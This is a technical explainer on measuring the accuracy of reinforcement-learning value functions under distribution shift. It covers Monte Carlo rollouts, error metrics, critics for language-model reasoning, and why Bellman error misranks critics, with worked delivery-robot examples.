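# Evaluating learned controllers under distribution shift: task reward, value accuracy and the stability of value estimates

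## What a value function predicts and what task reward leaves untested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from a numerical reward, either by trial and error or from records of past actions. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation is called the controller, or policy. Many controllers come with a learned value function, or critic, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. Evaluations usually report the reward the controller earned. This reward does not show whether the value function's predictions were right, and it is least informative about situations the controller rarely encounters.

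Consider a robot that delivers parcels inside an office building. Its state is whatever bears on what happens next: its position, its battery level, which doors are shut. Its actions are to drive forward, turn or wait. The designer sets a reward of 1 for the step on which the parcel reaches the right door and 0 for every other step. One attempt at a delivery is an episode. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from there on, with later rewards discounted:

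Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a delivery fifty steps away adds only about 0.6 to the return now, so maximising return favours faster delivery. At γ = 1, timing doesn't affect the return and the expected return is the probability of delivery, so the worked numbers below use γ = 1.

A value function comes in two forms. For a controller π:

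V(s) = the expected return from state s, if π chooses every action from then on

Q(s, a) = the expected return from state s, if the robot first takes action a and π chooses every action after that

A value function predicts how well one particular controller will do, faults included. The same cluttered corridor may have a value of 0.2 for a clumsy robot and 0.8 for a nimble one, and both figures can be correct. Methods differ in which controller's values they estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a widely used tutorial, describes the two main families. Q-learning aims to estimate the values of the best possible controller, while actor-critic methods, which train a separate controller alongside the critic, aim to estimate the values of the current controller. Anyone checking a prediction therefore has to specify which controller it describes, because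 otherwise a difference in definition will look like an error.

### Learning a prediction from the next prediction

Training data do not contain true values. As *Value Forcing* (2026) points out, each recorded step supplies only an immediate reward, and the learning method has to construct its own target from that. One option is to wait until the episode ends and use the return that actually followed. This is slow when episodes are long, and a single return can be a matter of luck. The common alternative is bootstrapping, which means learning a prediction from the next prediction. It rests on a relation known as the Bellman equation:

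Q(s, a) = the expected value of r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the controller takes there. Suppose the robot is at a junction where its predicted chance of delivery is 0.6. It drives one step, collects no reward, and reaches a spot where the prediction is 0.9. The target for the junction is now 0 + 0.9, and a learning rule that closes a tenth of the gap raises the junction's value to 0.63, even though no parcel has arrived yet. Over many such updates, the actual rewards at the ends of episodes come to influence the values of earlier states.

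Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used the same device in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, where they trained a tunnel-exploring robot to choose at each moment between continuing alone and calling a human operator. Their target is the sum of n observed rewards plus γⁿ times the highest predicted value at the state reached n steps later. A larger n puts more weight on observed reward and less on the predicted value.

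Bootstrapping updates one estimate from another, so if the 0.9 was wrong, the error passes into the junction's estimate. Missing data make this worse. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that when a dataset lacks even one step that the controller would go on to take, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the remaining data.

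How far such mistakes persist depends on where the data come from. A robot that learns by interaction can drive down a corridor it overrates, fail, and lower its estimate. An offline learner cannot correct itself this way, because it trains on one fixed dataset, collected by people or an earlier controller (the "behaviour policy"), and does not act until training is over. Levine and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, off-policy learning, in which the learner reuses old data but also keeps collecting more.

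Researchers have good reasons to train offline despite this handicap. In Levine and colleagues' healthcare example, letting a half-trained controller treat patients would be unacceptable, but records of past treatment already exist. Jiang and colleagues also trained their robot offline, using over 99,000 training sequences from 134 simulated navigation episodes.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

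Distribution shift is a difference between training conditions and the conditions of testing or use. The term covers three situations that need different tests.

In one kind of distribution shift, the environment stays the same but the controller visits different states from those in the data. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a toy example of a chain of 15 positions with a reward for reaching the right-hand end. The data come from a controller that moves left or right at random, so they cluster near the middle. The controller under test always moves right and spends its time near the goal, where the data are sparse.

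Robots show the same pattern. In *ROVE* (2026), a critic for a humanoid robot wiping a board overvalued moments when the writing was only partly erased. The robot's own runs rarely included recoveries from such states. A critic that also learned from videos of human recoveries gave those states lower values, closer to the real progress of the task.

Small errors can also carry a controller further from its data. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with imitation, where a controller copies the best action in each recorded state and errs with probability ε per step on states like those in the data. Over an episode of H steps, the best possible upper bound on the number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the learner can gather corrections in the states it reaches itself, the bound grows only with Hε. For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, ignoring constants, the bounds are ten mistakes per episode and one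 mistake per ten episodes. The result concerns copied actions rather than values, but in both cases one mistake leads to an unfamiliar state, where another is more likely.

A controller can also face distribution shift in familiar states, when it compares actions that are absent from the data. For example, if the human drivers in a dataset always passed a certain turning, the states at that junction are well covered, but the value of turning is a guess. Learning methods that pick the action with the highest predicted value may choose to turn only because that guess is too high, so they tend to favor overestimated actions. Jiang and colleagues add a penalty for high values on actions that their dataset barely covers. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), methods that learn values have theoretical guarantees when the data cover the states and actions that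 the tested controller would visit.

Finally, the environment itself may change. For example, the building gets new flooring, and wheels that used to grip now slip. A prediction of 0.9 that was accurate last month may be wrong today because the true value has changed. In the two earlier situations, the true value stays the same, but the prediction was never tested against it.

Some researchers use the term "distribution shift" only for this last case. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, count a shift only when something that generates the experience changes: the starting states, the sensors, the way hardware carries out the policy, the dynamics or the reward. Changing the rule that moves obstacles is therefore a shift, but obstacles moving one cell per step under a fixed rule are not, even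 though every step looks different. They class gaps in data coverage as a consequence of learning. Much of the offline literature calls those gaps distribution shift too, and this wider usage is more convenient for judging value estimates because a prediction can fail in any of the three ways. Under either usage, success under one shift is not evidence about another, because the ranking of methods across the benchmarks and experiments Wibowo, Santos and colleagues examined depended on which component changed.

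### Two controllers and a side corridor

Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, drive identically. Each succeeds in 90% of ordinary episodes. In 1% of episodes, a blocked hallway forces the robot into a side corridor, from which its true chance of success is 0.2. The robots differ only in what their value functions predict for that corridor.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in ordinary episodes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
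| True chance of success from the corridor | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Predicted chance from the corridor | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Value error (prediction minus true value) | +0.05 | +0.75 |
| Success over all episodes | 0.893 | 0.893 |

The bottom row is 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.20 for both robots, and the predictions do not enter the sum. As long as neither robot uses its value function while driving, no number of test deliveries will distinguish them by reward. B's error is then harmless too, because a critic that nobody uses after training can be badly wrong about a corridor without affecting deliveries.

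The error starts to matter once a decision depends on it. Suppose both robots call a human whenever the predicted chance of success falls below 0.5, and that this help raises success in the corridor to 0.9. A calls for help there and succeeds on 90% of visits, while B drives on and succeeds on 20%. Ten visits by each robot would usually reveal that gap. A's overall success rises to 0.900 while B's stays at 0.893. The overall gap is only 0.007 because the average weights the corridor by how often the robots go there, and an evaluator would need roughly 15,000 deliveries by each robot before that gap reached twice its standard error.

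That weight can change. Suppose the system gains a planner that compares routes by predicted value and, in a tenth of all deliveries, has to choose between the main hall, correctly valued at 0.90, and the side corridor. It would always choose the hall using A's values but the corridor using B's, so B's values would cause seven more failures per hundred deliveries. A test run before the planner was added would give the corridor a weight of only 1%, although B's error would make the planner use it much more often. A controller that picks its actions directly from Q-values faces this danger at every step, even without a separate planner.

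Robotics already uses value estimates in most of these ways. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) list several current uses in *RoboValue*, a benchmark for models that score a robot's progress from camera images: selecting training data, improving policies, planning, ranking candidate actions and detecting failures. They warn that errors can spread into both learning and execution.

*ValueFormer* (2026) describes a learned critic that monitors a sandwich-making robot and outputs a smooth estimate of progress and a separate probability of failure. When a disturbance made the robot skip the lettuce, the failure probability rose to 1.00 and triggered an alert to the operator, but the progress estimate barely changed. An operator who watched only the progress estimate would have had little reason to step in, much like B's operator, who never gets a call.

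The only other way B's error can do harm is through further training. If B keeps learning, bootstrapping copies the 0.95 back into the states that lead to the corridor, and the controller starts steering towards it. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) describes this hazard for controllers that learn from a fixed dataset and then continue learning by interaction. Such controllers enter unfamiliar states where Q-values can be very inaccurate, and updates based on those values can destroy a good initial policy. New experience would eventually correct B's estimate, but only after the robot had failed in the corridor enough times.

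### Performance, prediction and the choice of score

The corridor example distinguishes how well the controller performs from how accurate its predictions are, which a single score does not. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports both the reward earned by an agent trained on the video game Amidar and the gap between its predicted and actual values. In ordinary play, the prediction errors were small and centred on zero. But the agent consistently overestimated the value of states outside its usual path, including some that the experimenters created by altering the game.

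In that experiment, the agent also scored worst where its predictions were worst. This is some evidence that a drop in reward can be a sign of bad predictions, especially for agents like this one, which choose their moves by predicted value. But robots A and B perform equally badly in the corridor, so their reward there doesn't show which one has the accurate critic. Measuring accuracy requires comparing predictions directly with the returns that follow, in states chosen so that rare conditions appear often enough to affect the result.

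The delivery robot earns 1 for delivering a parcel and 0 otherwise, so it gets the same score whether it stalls in an empty corridor or across a fire exit. Evaluators who judge the robots by delivery rate are using the quantity that training was set up to raise, and a rate of 0.893 shows that training raised it. They cannot tell from the reward, or from an accurate prediction of it, whether delivery rate captures what the building's occupants need.

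## Value error: comparing a prediction with the return that follows

Value error is the predicted value minus the true value. Nobody can look up a true value, but a tester who can return a controller to a chosen state can estimate it by trial. For the delivery robot's side corridor, the measurement takes four steps:

1. Place the robot in the corridor, with the same doors shut and the same battery level each time, and note the predicted value.
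2. Let the controller drive until the episode ends, and add up the discounted rewards.
3. Repeat the run n times and average the returns.
4. Subtract that average from the prediction.

The runs come out differently because people get in the way, wheels slip, or the controller itself picks among actions at random. Researchers call this averaging Monte Carlo estimation, and they call each run a rollout. If G₁ to Gₙ are the returns of the n runs:

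measured error = V(s) − (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ) / n

To test a prediction Q(s, a), the tester forces action a on the first step and lets the controller choose every later action. If robot B delivers the parcel in 21 of 100 runs from the corridor, its prediction of 0.95 has a measured error of +0.74, close to the true error of +0.75.

Some tasks never end, so the tester has to cut the runs short. *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) estimates each controller's true return from 500 runs, cut at 10,000 steps, by which point discounting makes any later reward negligible. At γ = 0.99, a cut after 100 steps would lose more than a third of the return from a constant positive reward, so an accurate critic would appear to overestimate.

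### Signed, absolute and squared error

A critic's error differs from state to state, and researchers can summarize the errors in several ways. They usually call the average of the signed errors the bias. Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, so a few large errors count for more than many small ones. The table compares two invented critics, C and D, for the same robot at four places it visits equally often.

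| Place | True value | C's prediction | C's error | D's prediction | D's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main hall | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| Side corridor | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.5 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| Lift lobby | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| Ramp | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Average signed error | | | 0 | | +0.1 |
| Average absolute error | | | 0.3 | | 0.1 |
| Average squared error | | | 0.13 | | 0.01 |

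On bias alone, C looks like the better critic. Yet a planner using C's values would send the robot down the side corridor instead of the main hall, while D's values, all slightly too high, would lead to the right choice. *Smart Sampling* (2024) reports the standard deviation of the errors alongside their average for this reason, since a large standard deviation means that the errors are uneven across states and actions. The two figures together give the squared error:

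average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

For C this is 0 + 0.13, and for D it is 0.01 + 0.

*RUDDER* (2018) uses the same decomposition in another sense. It averages over the datasets that training might have drawn, for one fixed state and action, and the variance measures how much the prediction would change if training started again on new data. A learning method can have no bias in this sense and still produce a very inaccurate critic, because each dataset shifts the prediction differently.

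All of these averages, like average reward, can hide an error in a rare state. If robot B's only error is the +0.75 in the corridor, and the corridor makes up 1% of the states tested, its average absolute error is 0.0075. The square root of the average squared error is 0.075, which is ten times larger but still easy to overlook. Reporting the corridor's error separately avoids this problem.

### Comparing errors across tasks

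An error of 5 is trivial in a game with scores in the thousands but impossible in parcel delivery, so to compare tasks, researchers commonly divide the error by the magnitude of the controller's average true value. *Balancing Value Underestimation and Overestimation with Realistic Actor-Critic* (2021) estimates this kind of normalised bias by running the controller to collect 100 state-action pairs, drawing test pairs from them, and making 20 rollouts from each test pair.

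The value error divided by the average true value depends on where the designer set the zero of the reward scale. Suppose a task never ends, γ is 0.99 and the average true value is 10, so an error of 5 is 50%. Adding one point of reward to every step would add 100 to every value without changing which actions are best, and the same error would then be less than 5%. The ratio also becomes useless when gains and losses nearly cancel, because the average value is then close to zero.

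*Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* divides the squared error in a controller's estimated overall return by the squared difference between the true returns of that controller and the one that collected the data. Adding the same reward to every step does not change this difference. An estimate that the two controllers perform equally well would score 1, so a useful method has to score lower. The measure covers only the overall return, so it cannot locate an error in a particular state.

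Explained variance compares the prediction with the true value in each state. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the true values, so a perfect critic scores 1 and a critic that predicts the average everywhere scores 0. A high score can still leave large errors when the true values are widely spread. For example, if the true values are success probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.4, an explained variance of 0.8 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 0.18.

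### Whose value the rollouts measure

A value function predicts the return of one particular controller, so the rollouts used to check it have to come from that controller. The best possible controller's value is at least as high as any other's, so a critic's accurate predictions for a mediocre controller will seem too low if they are compared with that value.

Using the final version of a controller as the reference for earlier versions has the same drawback. Suppose a half-trained robot succeeds from some junction 50% of the time, its critic predicts 0.7, and the finished robot will succeed 90% of the time. The critic's error is +0.2 when measured against the half-trained robot's success rate but −0.2 against the finished robot's, so an overestimate would look like an underestimate.

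Sabatelli, Louppe and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating two value functions instead of one*, compared the values that agents predicted while learning Atari games with the returns the same agents earned after training. This comparison can reveal estimates that grow far beyond anything the agent ever earns, which was their main concern. It is less useful for judging accuracy midway through training. On the racing game Enduro, the post-training returns also differed greatly between learning methods, because some produced much better controllers.

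*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) instead uses the current controller's returns, even for Q-learning, which is meant to learn the best possible values. The current Q-values define a controller that always takes the action with the highest prediction. Q-learning updates its predictions as if this controller will choose the next action, so the controller's actual returns show whether the predictions are too high or too low.

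### How much noise the measurement contains

A finite number of runs gives only an estimate of the true value. When each run ends in success or failure and the true chance of success is p, the standard error of the average is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is about 0.031 with 256 runs. If a tester counts a prediction as correct when it lies within 0.05 of the measured value, that margin is only 1.6 standard errors at p = 0.5, so even a perfect prediction falls outside it about one time in nine. With 128 runs, this happens about one time in four. The problem almost disappears when p is near 0 or 1. At p = 0.9 with 256 runs, a perfect prediction falls outside the margin less than one time in a hundred.

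Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-Guided Gate*, score the reasoning steps of a vision-language model by sampling continuations, and they give a bound that holds for any returns between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − η, the average of m independent runs is off by no more than:

√(ln(2/η) / 2m)

For 256 runs, the bound is 0.085 at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 738 runs per state. The bound is conservative because it covers the worst possible spread of returns. Like the standard error, it halves when the number of runs quadruples.

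Noise in the returns affects bias much less than it affects the other measures, because returns above and below the expected value cancel in a signed average. One run from each of many states is therefore enough. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* estimates bias this way, comparing the prediction for each state and action the agent encounters with the return that followed. Measuring bias takes little computation because this method needs no resets.

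Noise in the returns adds to the average squared error because squaring removes the signs that would let it cancel. With one success-or-failure run per state, even a perfect critic would have an average squared error of 0.25 in states with a true value of 0.5. A tester can estimate this extra variance and subtract it. The tester can also split the runs from each state into two halves, compute the signed error against each half's average return, and multiply the two errors. The noise in the halves is independent, so the product equals the true squared error on average.

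### Critics for language-model reasoning

Resets are unusually easy with language models. When a model solves a maths problem, the state is the problem plus the text written so far, so feeding that text back into the model restores the state exactly. Each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The value of a half-written solution is its chance of ending in the right answer.

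In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) used this property to test critics from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that trains a critic alongside the language model. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, they sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step, took the share of correct answers as the true value, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that value. They first released the work in 2024, and their largest model, DeepSeekMath 7B, is small by current standards.

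The PPO critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% during training. It often predicted high values for nearly hopeless solutions and low values for solutions almost certain to succeed. A method without a critic, which estimated value as the average return of a few fresh continuations (nine by default), was accurate 70–90% of the time.

Noise in the reference cannot explain the critic's misses, since it would push at most about 11% of perfect predictions outside the band. The percentages also depend heavily on which states the test contains. An average of nine outcomes can only be a multiple of 1/9, and none of these multiples lies within 0.05 of 0.5. Much of the fresh continuations' accuracy must therefore have come from states where success or failure was almost settled.

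Kazemnejad and colleagues also report an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9 for the PPO critics, which they take as a sign of good training. Critics with these scores could still miss often. If the true values had a standard deviation of 0.4, typical errors would be 0.13 to 0.22, far outside the band. A critic can also raise its explained variance by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones within a solution.

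The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked how often the critic gave its highest value to the step with the highest measured value. For most of training, the rate was close to chance, or one in five. The researchers could identify the best step with high accuracy from the fresh continuations, so near-ties between steps are unlikely to explain the critic's poor performance.

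The critic's error also grew later in a solution, while the error of the estimates from fresh continuations shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data so closely that the critic can rely on memory, whereas later steps are more varied, but they did not test this explanation separately. If it is right, a controller can move into unfamiliar states within a single episode of an otherwise familiar task.

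Two later papers compare critics with simple predictors. *Hista and Numca* (2026) introduces a benchmark of reasoning states with values estimated by large-scale Monte Carlo sampling, and scores critics by average absolute error. It finds that the estimates of PPO critics regularly degenerate to a simplistic baseline that gives no useful guidance. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trains critics to fit one fixed value function, so the target does not change as the controller learns. Its baseline predicts the average reward of eight attempts for every state, which approximates the values poorly. A critic's error is hard to interpret without such a baseline, because a constant prediction would also do well on problems where the chance of success barely changes from step to step.

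### Whether the critic predicts the direction of change

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether PPO critics at least predict when a solution is getting better or worse. PPO uses the critic to assign credit to each token. In the paper's setting, the difference in credit between two neighbouring tokens equals the predicted change in value between them, so a predicted change with the wrong sign gives more credit to the wrong token.

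They took five checkpoints from the training of Qwen3-8B-Base and had each one write eight solutions to each of 64 training problems. At nine points in every solution, from 10% to 90% of its length, they sampled 128 continuations. Doing this for both standard PPO and their own method took about 5.9 million continuations. They then checked whether each measured change between neighbouring points had the same sign as the change the critic predicted.

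The standard critic's predicted change in the chance of success had the same sign as the measured change 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one answer, the model wrote that an equation had only one solution when it had more. The measured chance of success fell by 0.992 across that step, while the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

Small changes are hard to measure with 128 continuations, because the difference between two noisy averages is noisier than either. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only measured changes larger than one estimated standard error. If a true change is exactly one standard error in size, its measured sign will be wrong about 16% of the time, but only about 4% of the time among measurements that pass this filter. At the last checkpoint, only a third of the intervals in the standard PPO run passed. Random measurement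 noise would pull agreement towards 50% but not below it, so it does not explain the fall to 45.91%.

Their alternative critic outputs an increment for each token and adds the increments up. The design follows from Bayes' rule. If V is the chance of success before a token and V′ the chance after it:

log(V′ / (1 − V′)) = log(V / (1 − V)) + log(P(token | success) / P(token | failure))

The last term compares how likely the model is to write that token in solutions that end correctly and in solutions that don't. If the chance of success is 1/2 and the token is twice as likely in correct solutions as in incorrect ones, writing it raises the chance to 2/3.

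To isolate the effect of this design, the researchers trained both kinds of critic for the same fixed language model with the same loss function. On the filtered changes, the standard critic predicted the right direction 51.14% of the time (95% interval 49.54 to 52.74) and the new one 53.94% (52.59 to 55.33), an improvement that still leaves it only slightly better than chance. The gap widened to between 4.9 and 7.4 percentage points over the last four checkpoints of full training, but there each critic was tested on solutions written by its own model.

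On solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the new critic also had lower absolute error and more predictions within 0.05 at every position tested. Its error still grew towards the end of a solution, as the PPO critic's did in the earlier study.

Wang and colleagues report a larger gain, of 15 to 20 percentage points, on a measure that is less informative about value error. The measure subtracts the predicted value from the final reward and checks whether the result has the same sign as when the measured value is subtracted instead. When the reward is 0 or 1, any prediction strictly between 0 and 1, however inaccurate, gives a positive difference after a success and a negative difference after a failure. Two critics can therefore score differently only on predictions at or beyond those limits, or in states where all the continuations had the same outcome.

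### When resets are impossible or runs cost too much

In most environments, the tester can't restore an arbitrary state. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that Gym, a standard software interface for reinforcement learning environments, only allows resets to the start of an episode. The tester can still compare predictions with returns in states that the controller reaches on its own. This gives a good estimate of average bias in ordinary conditions but very little data on rare ones. Collecting 100 visits to the delivery robot's side corridor would take about 10,000 deliveries.

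Even where resets are possible, the runs may take too long. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter language model to play the number puzzle 2048 and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The model takes 3 to 6 seconds per move, and a game of 2048 can last hundreds of moves. At 300 moves per game, 100 rollouts from a single state would take one to two days if played one after another.

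Yu and colleagues instead have a random player finish the games. In the game 2048, it completes more than 1,000 rollouts in under three seconds, so the average contains little noise. But that average estimates the value of random play, which differs from how the language model plays. They accept this limitation and describe the estimate as theoretically suboptimal.

The same shortcut would distort a measurement of value error. Suppose a robot driving at random gets out of the side corridor and delivers its parcel 2% of the time. Robot A's prediction of 0.25 is 0.05 above its true value, but compared with random driving it would appear to be 0.23 too high. More rollouts would measure the random robot's success rate more precisely, but they wouldn't remove this distortion. Adding a constant wouldn't correct it either, because the gap between competent and random driving is larger in some places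 than in others.

In Sokoban, random play rarely solves the puzzle, so most rollouts earn nothing and the estimated values of different actions lie close together. Yu and colleagues found that 10 rollouts per estimate produced better Sokoban controllers than 100 or 1,000. They attribute this to larger averages diluting the rare successes. That explanation seems incomplete, since averaging more runs reduces the noise without changing the expected gap between two actions. In 2048, training with 10 rollouts per estimate did worse than training without rollouts, while 100 and 1,000 did better.

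The 2048 result shows that a biased value can still be useful for training. Using such a value to judge a critic requires more evidence. A tester could run the real controller from a sample of states, including rare ones, and measure how much its returns differ from the lower-compute substitute's in each state.

A tester who has only offline data cannot make this check. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood* (Yao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) estimates the value of an unrecorded action from similar recorded ones, because the dataset contains neither the action's reward nor its true value. The paper's theoretical guarantee assumes that true values change little between neighbouring actions. Other researchers use quantities they can compute without new runs, such as the Bellman error, which is the gap between a prediction and the target built from the next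 prediction.

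## Bellman error and other substitutes when the true value is unknown

Often the only evidence about a new controller is a log of the states, actions and rewards that an earlier controller produced. Suppose the delivery robot's log contains forty visits to the side corridor, and the old controller reversed out every time. The new controller would drive on, but the log only records what happened after reversing, so it contains no return to compare with the new controller's predictions.

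Importance sampling reuses the old runs, giving more weight to those the new controller would have been likely to produce. The weighted average is right in expectation, but *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that its variance grows exponentially with the length of a run. If the old controller picks the new controller's action half the time at each of 20 junctions, only about one run in a million matches throughout, and that run gets a weight of about a million. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) adds that testers may not know how the old controller chose its actions. The weights are also ill-defined when the new controller always picks a single action from a continuous range.

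The Bellman error needs no such weights, because testers can approximate it from single recorded steps:

ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − the expected value of [r + γQ(s′, a′)]

The Bellman error is the gap between a state's predicted value and the expected sum of the reward and the discounted predicted value of the next state. It is zero everywhere for the true value function. A recorded step supplies one sample of that sum, and the gap between the prediction and the sample is the temporal-difference (TD) error. The two errors are identical when both the environment and the controller are deterministic.

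### Value errors that cancel

Write each prediction as the true value plus a value error Δ. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so they drop out of the subtraction and leave an identity that Fujimoto and colleagues use throughout their analysis:

ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ × the expected value of Δ(s′, a′)

Bellman error is the current value error minus the discounted value error one step later. If a critic overestimates every value by 100 and γ is 0.99, its Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1. If another critic's errors are +1 or −1 at random, its errors at the next step average to zero. Its Bellman error also has size 1, although its predictions are a hundred times closer to the true values.

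In a task that ends, a constant error in the value estimates appears in the Bellman error at the last step, where there is no next prediction to cancel it, but averaging over all the steps makes it look small. With γ = 1, an overestimate of 0.2 throughout a fifty-step delivery gives a Bellman error of zero on the first 49 steps and 0.2 on the last, for an average of 0.004.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove how far apart the two kinds of error can be, averaging over the states and actions that the tested controller itself visits:

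average |ε| / (1 + γ) ≤ average |Δ| ≤ average |ε| / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 can correspond to an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The lower limit applies when the value error flips sign at every step, and the upper limit when it is constant.

Keeping the signs of the Bellman errors removes the ambiguity, because the value error at a state equals the expected discounted sum of the Bellman errors along the steps that follow. But when we add up the discounted TD errors along a run, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the first prediction minus the return. This is the same Monte Carlo comparison, which needs runs by the controller under test.

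### When the log lacks a step

Fujimoto and colleagues use two states to illustrate how a gap in the log lets wrong values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. From s₀ the only action leads to s₁, every reward is zero, and so every true value is zero. The log contains the step from s₀ to s₁ but nothing that happens afterwards. Now let the critic predict:

Q(s₀) = C and Q(s₁) = C / γ

The Bellman error on the only recorded step is C − γ(C / γ) = 0, but the value error at s₀ is C, which can be any number. With C = 50 and γ = 0.99, the critic predicts 50 at s₀ and about 50.5 at s₁, when the true values are both 0. Conversely, if Q(s₀) is 0 and Q(s₁) is −C / γ, the Bellman error is C even though the critic is right about s₀, the only state in which the log records an action.

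Robot B's error could arise in the same way. If its log ends after the robot turns into the side corridor, a critic that predicts 0.95 both before and after the turn has no Bellman error there, even though the true chance of delivery is 0.2.

### Experiments on simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues looked for these effects in five standard tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which simulated bodies learn to move. They tested a fully trained expert controller and collected the logs with noisier versions of it. At noise level 0.5, the controller took a random action half the time and had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 added to its actions.

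The researchers trained critics on these logs by two methods. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the critic to minimise the squared TD errors in the log. Fitted Q-evaluation repeatedly trains the critic towards targets computed from a frozen copy of itself. The table gives each critic's mean squared Bellman error and its mean absolute value error as a fraction of the controller's average true value.

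| Task and noise in the log | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, none | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1375.71 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Hopper, 0.4 | 1.08 | 0.60 | 214.92 | 0.40 |
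| Humanoid, 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On HalfCheetah at noise 0.5, the critic with the lower Bellman error had twice the value error of the other. Bellman error also fails to track accuracy within a single method. As the noise rose from 0.1 to 0.5, residual minimisation's Bellman error on HalfCheetah fell from 2.02 to 0.09 while its value error grew from 0.36 to 0.50. Fitted Q-evaluation had a lower value error than residual minimisation on every noisy log in all five tasks.

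Squaring the errors might explain part of the contrast, but a smaller experiment avoids this problem by using average absolute errors for both Bellman error and value error. The researchers trained critics on a single 1,000-step HalfCheetah run generated by the tested controller, so no relevant step was missing. The critic trained by residual minimisation had a Bellman error of 0.41 and a value error of 23.39, while a critic trained directly on the observed returns had errors of 2.76 and 2.75. Cancellation alone was therefore enough to make Bellman error rank the two critics in the wrong order.

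Fujimoto and colleagues did find that lower Bellman error usually went with lower value error when they tested critics on the controller's own runs and compared only those trained by the same method. For residual minimisation, the correlation was between 0.74 and 0.99 across the five tasks. For fitted Q-evaluation, it was between 0.72 and 0.81 on four tasks but only 0.11 on Humanoid. They suggest that critics from one method tend to have similar biases, so the cancellation affects them about equally. This also explains how residual minimisation can be reasonably accurate when trained on the controller's own runs.

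The relationship did not hold on logs with a noise level of only 0.1. For critics trained by residual minimisation, the correlation between Bellman error and value error ranged from −0.46 to −0.83, so lower Bellman error went with higher value error. For fitted Q-evaluation, the correlation was 0.85 on Hopper and −0.90 on Walker2d, and a tester with only the log could not have known which sign to expect.

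### Fitted Q-evaluation and its dependence on generalisation

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates the values of a chosen controller from another controller's data:

1. Freeze a copy of the current critic.
2. For each recorded step, find the action a′ that the tested controller would take in the next state, and compute the target r + γQ(s′, a′) with the frozen copy.
3. Train the critic to match these targets.
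4. Replace the frozen copy with the updated critic and repeat.

Residual minimisation has no frozen copy, so training can also close the gap by moving the next prediction towards the current one. In the two-state example, the predictions could settle at 50 and 50.5. Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't adjust the target to fit the prediction, so the target at an unrecorded action changes only when the network generalises from recorded actions.

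How well this works depends on the accuracy of those targets. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a round of exact updates reduces the largest value error in the log if that error is larger than γ times the largest expected error at the next step. For example, if the largest error in the log is 10 and γ is 0.99, the errors at the next steps, many of them at actions the log never recorded, have to stay below about 10.1. A network has to generalise this well while it is still training, when the features it has learned may not yet be relevant.

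Theoretical guarantees usually also assume Bellman completeness, which Liu and colleagues describe. Under this assumption, if the network can represent a value function, it can also represent the target built from that function. Researchers cannot confirm this from a log for actions the log does not include.

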